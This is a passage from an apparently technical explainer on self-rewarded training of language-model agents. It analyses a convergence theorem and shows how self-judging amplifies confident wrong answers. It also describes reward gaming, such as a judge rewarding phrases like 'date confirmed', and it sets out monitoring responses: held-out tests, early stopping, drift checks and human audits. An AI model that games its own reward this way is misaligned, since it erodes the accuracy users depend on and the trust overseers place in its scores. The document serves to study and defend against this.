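The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and $n$ is the number of examples per round. $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability, across all rounds and prompts, that the policy assigns to its most likely answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability gap between the most likely answer and the second most likely.

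The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the starting model's uncertainty soon has little effect. The first term shrinks with more examples per round, but not with more rounds. This pattern fits the fast early gains and later plateau that Yuan and colleagues saw, although their reward was a score obtained by prompting the model.

The guarantee is about confidence, because $y_T^*$ is the policy's most probable answer, which may be wrong. With this reward and $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the policy starts by giving call B, which has the wrong date, a probability of 60% and call A 40%. B rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Each round brings the policy closer to the theorem's standard of success, but the policy also gets the date wrong more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* describes a similar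 end point for majority voting but calls it "model collapse".

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds align the model with itself, not with an outside preference. They also assume that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero in every round, but $c$ can be tiny for long answers. If the favourite answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is about 0.00003. Even with $\gamma\delta = 1$ and the hidden factors ignored, each round then needs about 38,000 examples before the first term drops to 1, and the bound is uninformative until it does. A short tool call would need far fewer examples.

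The theorem doesn't directly cover prompted verdicts. A judge that compares A with B, or has information that the user is in London, may rate A higher even if the policy usually writes B. Prompted self-evaluation could correct a tendency that log-probability can only strengthen, but it could also reward phrases that log-probability would not, such as "date confirmed". A theorem about prompted verdicts would need some assumption about how the judge's scores relate to correctness, an assumption this theorem avoids by measuring success as confidence.

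### Noticing trouble and responding

A rising score from the judge is weak evidence of progress, so developers need to test the agent on fresh tasks with verified outcomes after each round. If they reuse the same tasks to decide when to stop, they gradually favour policies that happen to do well on those tasks. The test also has to be large enough to detect a decline. In the earlier example, where accuracy fell from 68% to 62%, two separate tests of 200 tasks could easily miss the drop, because the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points. With 1,000 tasks each, it is about 2 points. The tasks should cover every kind of work the agent does, as Long and colleagues' stable visual scores show.

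Such a test makes early stopping possible. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their largest training set, and accuracy on this held-out set peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests. Stopping there preserved most of the gain. But early stopping doesn't remove shared errors that have already grown. In the three-class calculation with equal acceptance rates, accuracy never falls, so this rule would never stop training.

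Drift from the starting model is another warning sign. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, jumped just as accuracy began to fall. Training already included a small penalty for this divergence, but it wasn't enough to prevent the collapse. Long and colleagues used no such penalty, and it's unclear whether one would have saved the aim-only run.

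Repeated DPO may limit drift only within each round. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference and doubles the odds of call B over call A, those odds are 16 times higher after four rounds. Measuring drift from the original model would reveal this cumulative change. A tighter limit holds back good changes as well as bad ones, so it works best alongside a test of verified accuracy.

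Shafayat and colleagues tried two other approaches. Training on fixed majority answers from the original model was much more stable and gave comparable accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed reward gaming, even when they chose those problems by how often the model's answers agreed. An agent could likewise start with unambiguous dates, though it would then learn little about ambiguous ones such as "3/4".

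Human audits should continue throughout training because the errors change. Long and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 97 of 100 cases, but that check covered answer scores and labels for finished models, not the verdicts during the run that collapsed. Audits also need to record the kind of error. In the three-class calculation, wrong calls fall from 52% of those accepted in the first round to 30% in the third, but shared errors rise from 31% to 76% of the wrong calls. To find shared errors, the auditor has to check each date against what the user meant, without relying on the judge's explanation.
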